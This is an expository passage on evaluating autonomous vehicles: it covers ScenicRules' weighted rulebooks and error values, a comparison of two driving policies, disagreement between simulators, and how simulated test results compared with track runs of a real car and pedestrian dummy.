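A vehicle has to meet many requirements, and some matter far more than others. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) ranks 19 driving rules in a "rulebook" and compares runs by their "error value", which is the sum of the weights of all violated rules. A rule with $m$ rules ranked below it has a weight of $2^m$.

In the paper's small example, the four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, and "no collision" has the highest weight. A run with a collision and too little clearance on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. A run that breaks every rule except "no collision" scores 6, so no combination of lesser violations can outweigh a collision. The error value is graded, but it is computed entirely from Boolean verdicts, so it ignores how badly the car broke each rule.

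Each rule also has a violation score, which is positive when the car breaks the rule. For collisions, the score is based on the kinetic energy that the car and the other road user lose or gain, so unlike the overshoot in the braking study, it reflects the force of the crash. For leaving the road, the score starts with the area of the car that is outside the road. That area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so Chang and colleagues add the car's squared distance to the road.

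They tested two driving policies, one written by hand and one trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of runs that broke at least one rule, followed by the average error value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scenarios | Handwritten policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6%, 0.127 | 96.9%, 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4%, 0.124 | 97.7%, 0.161 |
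| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3%, 0.470 | 96.5%, 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0%, 0.265 | 92.7%, 0.105 |

Almost every near-accident run broke some rule, so a single verdict on the whole rulebook can hardly distinguish the policies in those runs, although their error values differ by a factor of about two. In common scenarios with vehicles only, the verdicts differ widely but the error values are nearly equal, presumably because most of the learned policy's additional violations were of minor rules.

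The weights preserve the ranking of the rules when comparing two single runs, but averaging error values over several runs brings back the trade-off between rules that the ranking was meant to avoid. With the weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, a policy that causes one collision in two runs and otherwise drives perfectly averages 4, the same as a policy that breaks only the second rule in both runs.

The rulebook agreed with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths 80.9% of the time. Individual people agree with the majority about 84% of the time, so there isn't much room for improvement. Small changes in wording affected the results. Checking whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road reversed the preferred path in 69 pairs.

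A falsifier can also search with ranked rules. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* describes four samplers, two of which use the rulebook's evaluation of each run to choose the next run. Keeping the rules separate avoids combining metres, speeds and comfort into one ρ.

### When simulators disagree

Whether a perception error causes a crash also depends on the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road with three curves in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. When they searched with two simulators at once and favoured roads on which the two simulators gave close results, the share rose to 70%.

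*SimFusion* (Sorokin et al.) compared fast, simplified simulators with detailed ones on 592 scenarios. The verdicts agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so nearly all the agreement was on passes. For the first system, the fast simulator supplies the true positions of obstacles, so it resembles the always-right stand-in. But it also simplifies how the car moves, so a difference in the verdict could come from either change.

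To check simulated results against a real vehicle, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 1,294 encounters between a turning car and a hesitating pedestrian, then repeated seven of them on a test track with a real car and a dummy. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures violated this requirement, and 14 of the 15 based on simulated passes satisfied it. The simulated results therefore predicted the track results fairly well, though 23 runs is a small sample.

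Perception errors appeared to cause only one of the six violations on the track. In that run, the only one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy, the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Poor planning caused four of the other violations, and a wrong prediction of where the dummy would move caused one. A system-level violation is therefore weak evidence against the perception component until someone traces its cause.

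The robustness values were less reliable than the verdicts. The run that hit the dummy had ρ = −0.44, while another run reached −0.92 without a collision. The requirement measures distance from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. The same distance can therefore mean contact at the front and a clear gap at the side. One encounter had ρ = 3.35 in simulation and −0.56 in one of its track runs.

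The simulated values of ρ were also too small to guarantee the verdicts on the track. The largest ρ among the seven simulated encounters was 3.45. In the four track runs with accurate position data, the real car's path differed from the simulated paths by 5 to 11 on average, measured by the largest deviation, with a metre and a second counted equally.
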